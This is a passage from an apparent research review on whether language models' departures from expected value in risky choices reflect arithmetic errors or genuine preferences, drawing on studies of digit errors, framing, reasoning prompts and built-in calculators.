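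The theory covers intuitive estimates, and Khaw and colleagues explicitly exclude valuations that people reach by symbolic calculation. A model that answers immediately might make something like an intuitive estimate, since Yuchi and colleagues could read rough magnitudes from models' internal representations. But there is no evidence that models correct for noise as the theory requires. A model that writes out 0.37 × 1,840 is calculating symbolically, so the theory doesn't apply to its mistakes.

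### Valuations as a check on choices

Researchers can separate noise from preferences by asking for values as well as choices. In the running example, they could ask what prize, paid with probability 62%, would make B as good as A. The answer is $1,098.06, and it stays the same if both probabilities are divided by ten. A $5 error in A's total moves the answer by about $8 in the original pair and $81 in the scaled-down pair, but the average answer doesn't change if errors in both directions are equally likely.

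In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan and colleagues used this approach with 900 people and found no systematic common-ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the average valuation is reliable only for a risk-neutral chooser, because a curved utility function turns symmetric errors in utility into lopsided errors in dollars. This objection is weaker for a language model that maximises expected value.

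Choices and valuations can still differ when the underlying preference is stable. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens whenever one method is noisier than the other. Suppose a model compares A with a sure $675, and its error for A has a standard deviation of $5 when it chooses and $10 when it states a value. It will choose the sure amount 12% of the time but state a value below $675 for A 28% of the time. If the errors are symmetric, a stable preference requires only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50%.

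O'Donoghue and colleagues note that researchers rarely have enough repeated answers from one person to test this, so they study groups, in which people also differ from one another. Even under the paper's strictest assumptions, 80 to 90% of existing experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations and assumed normal errors, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 datasets, with no consistent direction. They caution that a rejection may mean the assumptions about noise are wrong. A researcher can question a single language model hundreds of times and test it individually, but repetition would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

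In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues make fewer assumptions about noise by measuring how long people take to choose. They asked 115 people to make each of 18 choices 11 times. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so the researchers inferred a preference for one option if, at every time limit, people had chosen it at least as often as the other. This method revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases, and common-ratio violations were still frequent.

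It is unclear what would replace decision time in a language model. The length of the model's written reasoning might vary with difficulty, but that depends on its training. The method also assumes that errors average to zero for each pair. A model that always undervalues A by $10 breaks this assumption, and the method would treat its miscalculation as a preference for B.

### How digit errors differ from economists' noise

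Economists' models usually assume that large errors are rarer than small ones, so flips disappear as the gap grows. The single-digit errors that Levy and Geva found do not fit this pattern. The researchers suggest that storing digits separately may even protect a model from small errors. Noise of 1% could turn 120 into 121 if the model stored the number as a single quantity, but it would be too small to change a digit stored separately.

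Suppose that exactly one digit is wrong in one of the totals, 680.80 or 675.80, and that every position and every wrong digit is equally likely. Of the 90 possible errors, 19 (21%) flip the choice. If B is instead worth $630.80, the gap grows to $50, but the share falls only to 14%. Normally distributed errors with s = $5 would flip that choice less than once in a trillion times, so an economist who saw such flips might reasonably conclude that they reflected a preference. Real errors aren't spread so evenly, though, and for a model such as Qwen3.5-2B, whose wrong products were off by an average of 1.1%, the economists' assumption is closer to the truth.

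Language models' arithmetic errors also fit poorly with the assumption that errors are symmetric and equally likely for every lottery. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2025 and earlier on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. Many mistakes were "close carry" errors, in which the model fails to carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10, or carries from one that adds up to 9.

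The partial products for A, 12,880 and 55,200, have a column that adds up to 10, and dropping its carry gives $670.80. The partial products for B, 2,180 and 65,400, have no column that adds up to 9 or 10. If close carries were the only source of error, the model would sometimes undervalue A by $10 and make no other mistake. Suppose it dropped the carry 10% of the time. It would choose B in 10% of trials in both the original and the scaled-down pair, and 18% of its paired choices would violate independence, split equally between the two directions. Most choices would still favour A, so the strong test would give the right answer.

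Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors were largely consistent with independent failures. If a model fails on each borderline column with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This supports the assumption that different columns are independent, but it doesn't show that a model makes a new error each time it computes the same sum.

Another common mistake was misalignment, in which a model shifts one of the numbers by one or more places before adding. Shifting 55,200 one place to the right turns A's sum into 12,880 + 5,520 = 18,400, so the model would value the lottery at $184. An error of that size would make the model prefer almost any alternative. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which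 matches its three-digit tokens. Misalignment may therefore depend on how many digits the numbers have, and it could recur across every lottery with payoffs of the same length. The sums in an expected-value calculation are much shorter than most of those in the experiment, so both kinds of error should be rarer there.

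## How often miscalculation explains models' departures from expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities conducted the largest count of how often arithmetic is to blame. They collected 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value, and sorted them by cause. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of these replies for any model, except in Zhipu AI's GLM family, where the share reached 11%.

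### 13,538 choices against expected value

The replies came from 14 models, an older and a newer one from each of seven families (GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, for example). Each model chose between a sure outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In 13 settings the gamble was part of a story. For example, an adviser to a drought-stricken region chooses between a crop that yields 4 tonnes of grain per hectare and one that yields either 7 or 1. In another setting, the model gambled for play money that a person could exchange for dollars. The researchers varied the sure outcome in steps to find where each model switched between it and the gamble.

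Two language models from other developers, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, judged every reply. They received the question, the reply, the chosen option and the correct expected value, but not the name of the model that had written the reply. A third model cast the deciding vote where they disagreed. The researchers measured the agreement between the two judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

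A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The verdicts that the researchers used scored between 0.66 and 0.95, which is good, but the lower end leaves some doubt about a rare cause such as miscalculation. If two judges each found a miscalculation in 5% of replies, they would agree on 90.5% of replies by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 would mean that they agreed on about 97%. They would disagree on the other 3%, which is more than half the size of the 5% being measured. The true share could be a few points higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be near 50%.

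The older models departed from expected value mainly because of the story. In GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, the story overrode the numbers more often than in any of their successors. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from older to newer models in all seven families, including from 35% to 93% in OpenAI's.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they give more weight to expected values, which older models could already calculate.

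### Replies that state no expected value

The judges could find a wrong expected value only if the model had written one down. Most models stated one in at least 93% of their deviations, but three did so much less often. The last column of the table shows what the share of miscalculations would be if every deviation without a stated expected value came from a miscalculation.

| Model | Deviations that state an expected value | Found to be miscalculations | Worst case |
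|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 31% | up to 5% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | up to 5% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 62% | up to 5% | 43% |
| GLM models | at least 93% | up to 11% | 18% |
| All others | at least 93% | up to 5% | 12% |

The worst case is much too pessimistic, because a model can rank two options correctly without stating either one's expected value. In one story, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a sure 5.5% annual return and a riskier fund. GPT-5.6 chose the sure return while acknowledging that the other fund had "higher expected returns". Its reply stated no expected value and contained no miscalculation. Still, because the figure for Llama 3.3 is low, the study provides little evidence about that model's arithmetic.

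GPT-5.6 stated an expected value in 94% of all its replies, but in only 62% of the replies that departed from expected value. If the two figures use the same weighting, replies that didn't state an expected value were nearly ten times as likely to depart from it. GPT-4o's figures, 54% and 52%, show no such link. The more likely explanation is that some stories made GPT-5.6 both more cautious and less likely to calculate, though skipping the calculation may instead have led it to worse choices. Only the pension-fund story clearly changed its choices.

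### When expected value is not the only calculation

The pension fund story also shows that it can be unclear what counts as a miscalculation. The riskier fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal probability. The average is 7%, which the study used as the expected value. Some models instead calculated the expected wealth from each dollar after ten years:

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

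A steady return of 8.0% a year would produce the same wealth. The riskier fund therefore has higher expected wealth than a sure 7.5%, despite its lower average return. A model that chose it would be maximising expected wealth but not average return.

The researchers' first screening marked such figures as wrong. The researchers later counted these figures separately, whether or not the model had calculated them correctly, and found 82, of which 74 came from the pension fund story. In 53 of the 82 replies, the model still chose the option with the higher average, so counting the figures separately affects at most 29 deviations, too few to change the overall result.

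Models can also go wrong after they have calculated the expected value. Claude Opus 5, which was not one of the 14 models, gave opposite answers in two replies to the same question, with a sure return of 5%. Both replies correctly gave the expected wealth as 2.16. They then adjusted for risk using a standard utility function, in which a larger γ means stronger risk aversion:

u(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

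In one reply, Opus 5 said the riskier fund was worth a steady 5.9% a year even with γ = 10, so it chose that fund. In the other, it said a γ of about 5 was enough to make the sure return better, so it chose the sure return.

The second reply was right. When the formula is applied to wealth after ten years, the riskier fund is worth about 3.7% a year at γ = 5 and about 2.8% at γ = 10. The 5.9% figure comes from applying the formula to a single year's growth. This serious numerical mistake supported the model's choice, but a check of the expected value would miss it, because the model ended up choosing the higher-EV option and so the choice wouldn't count as a deviation.

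### The same numbers with a different story

A model's written working may not have driven its choice, so evidence from the choices alone is valuable. Several experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues provide such evidence.

In one, they gave the models bare gambles with no story. They expressed each model's certainty equivalent as a position between the gamble's two payoffs:

u = (certainty equivalent − low payoff) / (high payoff − low payoff)

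For a 50/50 gamble, a u of 0.5 is risk-neutral and anything lower is risk-averse. The researchers used the bare gambles to predict u for any expected value and spread, then subtracted this prediction from the u they observed when the gamble had a context, such as a story or a named beneficiary. A model that only misjudged the numbers should misjudge them in both versions, so the difference should be close to zero. But the context clearly moved the switching point in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. A long story could also distract a model and make its arithmetic worse, but then the judges should have found more wrong expected values.

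In another experiment, the researchers changed only who would receive the winnings. The gamble was a 50% chance of 20 units of play money, and the table shows the certainty equivalents.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Half of 20 is the same calculation whoever gets the money, so arithmetic errors can't easily explain why three of these models were more cautious when choosing for a person. People tend to be risk-averse, and the models may have been adjusting their choices to match that preference.

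Payoff size also mattered. The gambles had expected values from $10 to $10 million, which the prompt stated. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10 but valued the largest gamble at about 8% less than its expected value. The discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. These models didn't need to multiply or add anything, and they are unlikely to misrank $9 million and $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout. If bad arithmetic were the cause, we would expect the weaker models to deviate more.

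In three stories that left open whether the model should maximise the quantity at all, changes of wording moved the switching point by 0.15 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. In some stories, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity. In three matched stories, where the low outcome had a stated consequence such as a bridge closing, the same changes moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06, although the models were just as far from expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a model is stable when the story points to a single rule, whether that rule is to maximise expected value or to avoid a disaster.

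### Why the share could be higher elsewhere

The gambles in this study needed very little arithmetic. With equal probabilities, the expected value is the midpoint of the two payoffs, so a gamble between 200 and 30 is worth

(200 + 30) / 2 = 115

No payoff in the stories has more than three digits before the decimal point, so it makes no difference whether a tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right. Some misreadings are also harmless, since a model that attached each probability to the wrong payoff would still get 115. But reading 62% as 26% in lottery B would cut the expected value from $675.80 to $283.40.

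In most of the choices, the options also differed widely in expected value. In the play-money gamble, the sure amount changed in steps of one unit, or 10% of the gamble's expected value. Under the noise model from the previous section, a language model whose totals had a standard error of 1% would almost never choose wrongly between this gamble and a sure 9 or 11, but it would choose wrongly between lotteries A and B about 30% of the time.

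The 5% figure is a share of deviations, so it depends on how often models deviate for other reasons. Suppose that, in 1,000 choices, a model deviates once because of a miscalculation and 19 times because of the story. Miscalculation then explains 5% of its deviations. If a researcher removes the story and those 19 deviations disappear, miscalculation explains 100% of the deviations that remain, although the model's arithmetic hasn't changed. Miscalculation could therefore explain a much higher share of deviations in tests of rationality that use bare lotteries with awkward numbers.

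The study also did not code replies from small models that answer immediately, like those that multiplied poorly in Bolton and colleagues' tests. There is strong evidence that miscalculation is a minor cause of departures from expected value when large models write out their reasoning about simple gambles, but the study gives no reliable estimate of its role in small models, difficult multiplications or answers without working.

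### Models that don't calculate

Models can also depart from expected value because they never calculate it. Mikaelson and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of 15 OpenAI models and tested them on the 50% chance of 20 units. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 could surely halve 20, so an arithmetic error is a poor explanation for its 7.57. The model probably often chose without working out the expected value, or gave it little weight.

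The earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked for written reasoning, as the first section described. They also came closer when all 11 sure amounts appeared in a single prompt instead of one per prompt. The researchers think both changes make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amounts. A model that does this will also give more stable answers, because the expected value doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

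The effect of showing the amounts together has another possible explanation. The list ran from 5 to 15, so its middle was 10, the same as the gamble's expected value. A model that switched halfway down the list would look risk-neutral without calculating anything. In their main tests, the researchers presented the amounts one at a time so that the range could not serve as a reference point. A list from 8 to 18 would separate the two explanations, because its middle would be 13 while the expected value would still be 10.

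Unstable choices are not a reliable sign of bad arithmetic either. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for this gamble changed by 1.46 units depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together, and by 0.95 depending on which option came first. Neither change affected the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its table shows that it was the least stable.) Opus 5 can certainly halve 20, and its replies to the stories suggest that its choices vary because it often treats the higher expected value as one consideration among several and decides afresh each time how much weight to give it.

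### What training in mathematics changes

The contrast between calculating badly and not calculating also matters for the results of Ge and colleagues. Their leading reasoning models chose much as an ideal expected-value maximiser would, while the conversational models' choices correlated with that agent's at less than 0.5. Reasoning models are better at arithmetic, so it is tempting to explain the difference that way. The three pairs of lotteries in the experiment make this harder to accept:

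| First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair appeared as possible gains and as possible losses. Only the first pair is close enough for a small error to reverse the choice. On just the versions with stated odds, a model that always got the other two pairs right and guessed on the first would have a correlation of 0.82 with the ideal agent. Random errors on the first pair therefore can't account for a correlation below 0.5. A repeatable error could, because a model that got the first pair wrong every time would have a correlation of 0.33.

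But a repeatable multiplication error should lead to the same choice whichever option comes first, and the order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models. These models also chose differently depending on whether the amounts were gains or losses, even though the size of the products is the same in both cases. They probably often chose without a reliable calculation.

The versions without stated odds also suggest that arithmetic is not the main obstacle. In these versions, the model saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. Longer lists require more addition, yet many models came closer to the ideal agent with 100 payoffs than with 20. This is weaker evidence than the effect of order, because short lists may misrepresent the true odds, which could also explain the improvement.

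To describe the difference between the two groups, Ge and colleagues fitted a formula in which the model chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

Here U_A and U_B are the values the model places on options A and B. The model chooses almost at random when β is close to zero and nearly always takes the option it values more when β is large. The values depend on an exponent σ, which plays the same role as ρ in the first section. The table compares related models on gains with stated odds. The researchers capped β at 1,000.

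| Conversational and reasoning model | σ | β |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 181 and 832 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.84 and 0.85 | 57 and 1,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.94 and 0.87 | 56 and 726 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.88 and 1.33 | 215 and 1,000 |

In each of the first two pairs of models, the estimated attitudes to risk are almost identical, but the reasoning model is much less random. The researchers warn against putting too much weight on the exact values, since three pairs of lotteries are too few to estimate so many parameters precisely. The general pattern is consistent with better arithmetic, but it is equally consistent with a model applying the same procedure every time.

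Training in mathematics could plausibly make a model better at multiplying and more inclined to choose the option with the higher expected value. A textbook problem with payoffs and percentages has one correct answer, found by calculating the expected values and picking the larger. A model trained on many such problems may learn to treat any prompt that looks like one the same way, while a conversational model may treat it as a request for advice.

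The Olmo models offer some evidence that the choice of procedure matters. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published intermediate versions, which Ge and colleagues also tested. After the first stage of its reasoning training, in which it learned from example answers, Olmo-3-7B-Think already had a β of 1,000 for gains. The conversational model started from that version and had a β of only 309 after its own first stage of training. That training more probably changed what the model does when it is given a gamble than damaged its arithmetic, since the model is unlikely to have lost the ability to compare 80% of 5,000 with 3,500.

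This may also help to explain why asking for mathematics often helped less than asking for a sentence. Ge and colleagues suggest that requesting a mathematical explanation makes conversational models wordier without making them more rational. Another possible reason is the order of the answer. Their prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could choose first and do the mathematics too late to affect its choice. They did not test whether the order mattered. Mikaelson's team asked for the reasoning before the answer, which brought the earlier OpenAI models closer to expected value.

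The effect varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further from the ideal agent when asked for either a mathematical or a one-sentence explanation. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed considerably when asked for a mathematical explanation, though not when asked for a one-sentence explanation.

### Ties

When options have the same expected value, correct arithmetic doesn't determine the choice. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on stories with three options of equal expected value. In one story, a coach in a championship game could gain half a point for certain, one point with a 50% chance or two points with a 25% chance.

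In a story about a trade dispute, the models took the certain option in 82% of cases when the prompt described possible gains and in 88% when it described possible losses. In the championship game, they chose the certain option 89% of the time when the score was tied, but the riskiest one 86% of the time when their team was behind. When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 calculated that the options were equal and reported indifference every time. The models could do the arithmetic, but their choices among equal options depended on the story.

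A model that chooses the safe option when expected values are tied can look risk-averse in a measurement. GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent of 9.5 for a 50% chance of 20 units suggests that it chose the gamble over a sure 9 but chose a sure 10 over the gamble, which puts the fitted switching point halfway between 9 and 10. Taken literally, 9.5 implies a utility exponent of about 0.93, which is mildly risk-averse. But the model never chose the option with the lower expected value, and Mikaelson and colleagues count this result as perfectly risk-neutral.

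### Correct decisions from wrong probabilities

A model can also calculate correctly from a wrong probability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts to solve programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. If p is the probability of success, the expected profit is

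p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

so a risk-neutral model should accept whenever p is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would succeed on about half of them.

Barkan and colleagues found that every model was overconfident, but that the models' decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, a contract might have an expected value of 60 cents by that estimate, and accepting it would be correct. If the true chance is 30%, the same contract loses 40 cents on average, and an observer who knows the true odds will record a deviation from expected value.

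Some models learned from their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed close to zero. A calculator would not have helped it, because the mistake was in its probability estimate, not in the multiplication.

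## What happens when models are given correct products or a calculator

If a model violates an axiom because it multiplied incorrectly, giving it the correct products should remove the violation. A researcher can test this by presenting the same lotteries several times and changing only how much of the worked arithmetic the prompt includes.

Lotteries A and B don't suit this test well because each has a single prize, so its only product is already its expected value. Lotteries F and G separate the steps better because each has a second prize. F pays $1,840 with probability 37% and $240 with probability 21%. G pays $1,090 with probability 62% and $350 with probability 18%.

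EV(F) = 680.80 + 50.40 = 731.20

EV(G) = 675.80 + 63.00 = 738.80

| Version | What the prompt adds | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | Nothing | Everything |
| Request to calculate | An instruction to work out both expected values first | Everything, but in writing |
| Correct products | 680.80 and 50.40 for F; 675.80 and 63.00 for G | Add, compare and choose |
| Correct totals | 731.20 for F; 738.80 for G | Compare and choose |
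| Calculator | A tool that evaluates expressions | Read, enter the expressions, compare and choose |

Comparing the versions helps locate the errors. A model that chooses consistently when given the totals but not when given only the products probably has trouble adding. In a test of independence, the researcher has to supply the figures for both the original and the scaled-down pair, since an error in either can produce a violation.

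### The removal rate

The removal rate is the share of apparent violations that disappear when the prompt supplies the correct arithmetic. Suppose a model produces 40 violations in 200 tests with the bare prompt. With correct products, 8 of the 40 remain, and 4 new ones appear among the 160 tests that the model had passed. The gross rate counts only the violations that went away, and the net rate also subtracts the new ones:

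gross removal rate = (40 − 8) / 40 = 80%

net removal rate = (40 − 8 − 4) / 40 = 70%

Even the 80% could be due to chance. A model with a 20% chance of a violation on every run of every test would produce about 40 violations in 200 tests. If the researcher repeated the bare prompt unchanged, only about 8 of those 40 would recur, which is a gross removal rate of 80% with no intervention. The repeat would also produce about 32 new violations in the other 160 tests, so the net rate would be about zero. A researcher who retested only the 40 failures would miss the new ones.

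Repeating the bare prompt shows how many violations disappear by chance. If 28 of the 40 violations recur, and 8 remain when the model is given the correct products, the products have removed 20 of the 28 that would have recurred without them, or 71%. If all 40 recur, the model's errors or preferences are stable, and chance explains none of the improvement.

If the 200 tests are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the net rate of 70% is wide, from about 49% to 82%. Accurate models need far more tests because they make few errors to remove. The table shows how often five recent models chose the option with the lower expected value in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*.

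| Model | When the gamble was worth more | When the sure option was worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Deviations from expected value needn't violate any axiom, but they give an idea of the numbers involved. With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, GPT-5.2 would need about 2,400 choices to produce 40 deviations. Lotteries with closer expected values or more awkward numbers would produce that many in fewer choices.

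The same study also shows why prompt versions should differ only in the figures they supply. Kimi K2.5's deviations rose to 26.1% on both kinds of trial in a condition the study labels "memory". If a researcher changed the session format and added correct products at the same time, an effect of that size could mask the effect of the products or be mistaken for it.

### Supplying a total also suggests using it

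Stating each lottery's expected value in the prompt suggests that the model should choose by expected value. A model might never miscalculate but have a genuine common-ratio preference, choosing B in the original pair and A in the scaled-down one. If it then chooses A both times because the prompt states the expected values, the violation disappears. The removal rate will count that violation as a miscalculation, although there was no wrong product to correct.

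Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, cites three studies, published between 1969 and 2020, as evidence that showing people statistics such as the expected value has little effect on how they value lotteries. Such statistics may well affect language models' answers more, since developers train the models to follow the prompt.

Several controls can separate the hint from the arithmetic:

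- **Products without totals.** The model gets 680.80 and 50.40 for F but not 731.20. This removes the multiplication errors without giving the model a single number by which to rank each lottery. Some of the hint remains, because the products are useful mainly for adding up.
- **Wrong totals.** The prompt swaps the two figures and gives 738.80 for F and 731.20 for G. A model that switches to F is following whatever number the prompt gives it. A model that checks the totals, or that has reasons of its own for choosing G, will stay with G.
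- **Irrelevant figures.** The prompt gives the same numbers but calls them catalogue codes. If violations fall anyway, the model may be reacting to extra digits or to a more mathematical-looking prompt.
- **An assigned utility function.** The prompt tells the model to value money by its square root and to choose the lottery with the higher expected utility. One version also supplies the correct expected utilities, which are 15.87 for A and 20.47 for B.

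The assigned utility function is the most informative control. Both versions specify what to maximise, so a difference between them can't come from a hint about the goal. Any choice of A is a mistake, whatever the model would otherwise have preferred. The square root is useful because B has the higher expected utility while A has the higher expected value, so a model that ignores its instructions and maximises expected value will choose the wrong option.

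The drawback is that a model given an explicit formula to maximise is more likely to calculate than one simply offered a gamble. A removal rate measured this way would apply to violations that occur while the model is trying to follow a formula, and could be too high or too low for ordinary choices.

### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have directly measured what share of expected-value errors disappears when models are given correct products or a calculator. Researchers have tested three related changes: asking models to reason in writing, telling them how to calculate expected utility, and building a calculator into a model.

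Asking for written reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, is similar to the "request to calculate" version. In a 2024 comparison by Liu and colleagues, which Ku and colleagues summarise, it made models' choices almost completely rational. The models had to calculate their own products, so they may have improved because they multiplied better or because they decided to multiply at all. Another result from the study favours the second explanation. When the models had to predict what people would choose, they predicted highly rational choices, although real people are much less rational. They seem to have used expected value even when it was a poor way to predict people's choices.

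Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested instructions instead of answers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 70B, 16 questions from psychology experiments and ran each question 100 times. Six of the questions concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs. The researchers then tried to correct the models' biases in several ways:

| Addition to the prompt | Questions | Change in rational answers |
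|---|---|---|
| "Think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility | Preferences | +4.3 points |
| The same sentence | Beliefs | +3.3 points |
| A sentence asking for the role of an ordinary retail investor | Preferences | −3.9 points |
| Rational investor, plus a four-step procedure for expected utility | Three on risk | −10 points, not statistically significant |
| Rational investor, plus a summary of known human biases to avoid | Three on risk | −29 points |

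The first three rows compare each addition with the original prompt, and the last two compare it with the rational-investor sentence alone.

Under the four-step procedure, the models had to list every possible level of wealth, compute its utility, weight it by its probability and add up the results. The procedure supplied no products and required only that the utility function be concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The models therefore had more arithmetic to do than before, and some of it had no single right answer. The order of the answer may also have been a problem. In the paper's example prompt, the model has to state its choice before giving an explanation of fewer than 50 words. If the researchers kept that format, the models made their choices before doing the calculation.

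Correct arithmetic also wouldn't settle at least one of the three risk questions. In one scenario, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios lead to the same final amounts, either a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure amount in the first scenario and the gamble in the second in all 100 runs, so repeating the prompt would not have removed the inconsistency. Every option has an expected value of $1,500, so supplying the expected values would have given the models no reason to choose one over another, though it might have alerted them that the two scenarios were the same.

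The rational-investor sentence seems to have worked by changing how the models approached the questions. On the preference questions, it raised the share of answers that the models labelled analytical by 11.4 points, and analytical answers were 40 points more likely to be rational. After Bini and colleagues adjusted for this label and the models' stated confidence, almost none of the sentence's effect remained. A model's description of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a prompt can change the number of violations without supplying any arithmetic, which is the reason to include irrelevant figures as a control.

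### A calculator inside the model

Dietz and Klakow took the most direct approach to arithmetic errors by building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. Their Integrated Gated Calculator (IGC) needs no written steps. Once the user's question is complete, a small trained network finds the digits and the operation in the model's internal representations. Ordinary computer code does the calculation, and a second trained network feeds the result into the tokens that follow. Adjustable gates control how strongly the result affects each of these tokens, so the calculator can have little or no effect when a question needs no arithmetic.

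One study compared a model that had a calculator with a version of the same model that had the same number of added parameters and the same training data but no calculator. The test used whole numbers of up to five digits.

| Operation | Without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

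Multiplication, the step that expected values mainly depend on, improved by far the most. The gain shows that more training on arithmetic was not enough to fix multiplication in a model of this size, at least with the 10,000 examples the researchers used.

Dietz and Klakow also tried a hybrid in which information could bypass the calculator, but its accuracy was less stable and lower overall. They suspect that the bypass learned rough rules faster than the rest of the system learned to use the calculator, and that these rules then interfered with the calculator. An ordinary model with an external calculator might have a similar problem if it sometimes uses its first guess instead of the calculator's result.

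The IGC can't yet choose between two lotteries. It carries out only one operation per question, and comparing expected values takes two multiplications and a comparison. It represents a number with up to ten digits and an end marker but no decimal point, so 0.37 × 1,840 would have to become 37 × 1,840. It also doesn't handle word problems, in which the model must work out what to calculate. Its gates could still be useful in an experiment on choices, because they let researchers measure how much a calculation's result affects what the model writes next.

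### Calling, entering and acting

An external calculator has none of these limits, but a model with access to one can still fail in several places. The record of its calls to the tool shows where:

| What the record shows for A and B | Where the model failed |
|---|---|
| No call, and the answer "B" | Calling the tool |
| 0.37 × 1,480 = 547.60, and the answer "B" | Entering the right expression |
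| 680.80 and 675.80, and the answer "B" | Acting on the result, unless it prefers B |

These failures compound. If a model calls the tool on 90% of trials, enters both expressions correctly on 95% of those, and acts on the result in 80% of the correctly entered cases, it completes all three steps on 68% of trials. In the other 32%, better arithmetic would help only where the model skipped the tool and calculated for itself.

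Researchers should compare all trials with a calculator available to all trials without one. Comparing trials where the model called the calculator to trials where it didn't would be misleading, because the model may call it mainly when the numbers are difficult. The trials with calls could then show more violations even if the calculator helped every time.

Entering the right expression involves more than copying digits. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models sometimes computed a geometric mean or an expected logarithmic utility in place of the expected value. For the riskier pension fund from the previous section, which returns 12% or 2% a year, the geometric mean is slightly below the 7% average:

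√(1.12 × 1.02) − 1 ≈ 6.9%

A calculator evaluates either expression correctly, but the model still has to select which one to enter. A model that alternates between them may choose inconsistently between the fund and a sure return of 6.95%.

Failures at the last stage may also be common. A calculator would only have given the older models in that study figures they could already work out.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) describes a way to isolate the step at which a model fails. Six models took multiple-choice tests in which they could answer or refuse, under different rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. If a refusal scores zero, a model with probability p of being right should answer whenever

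p × reward − (1 − p) × penalty > 0

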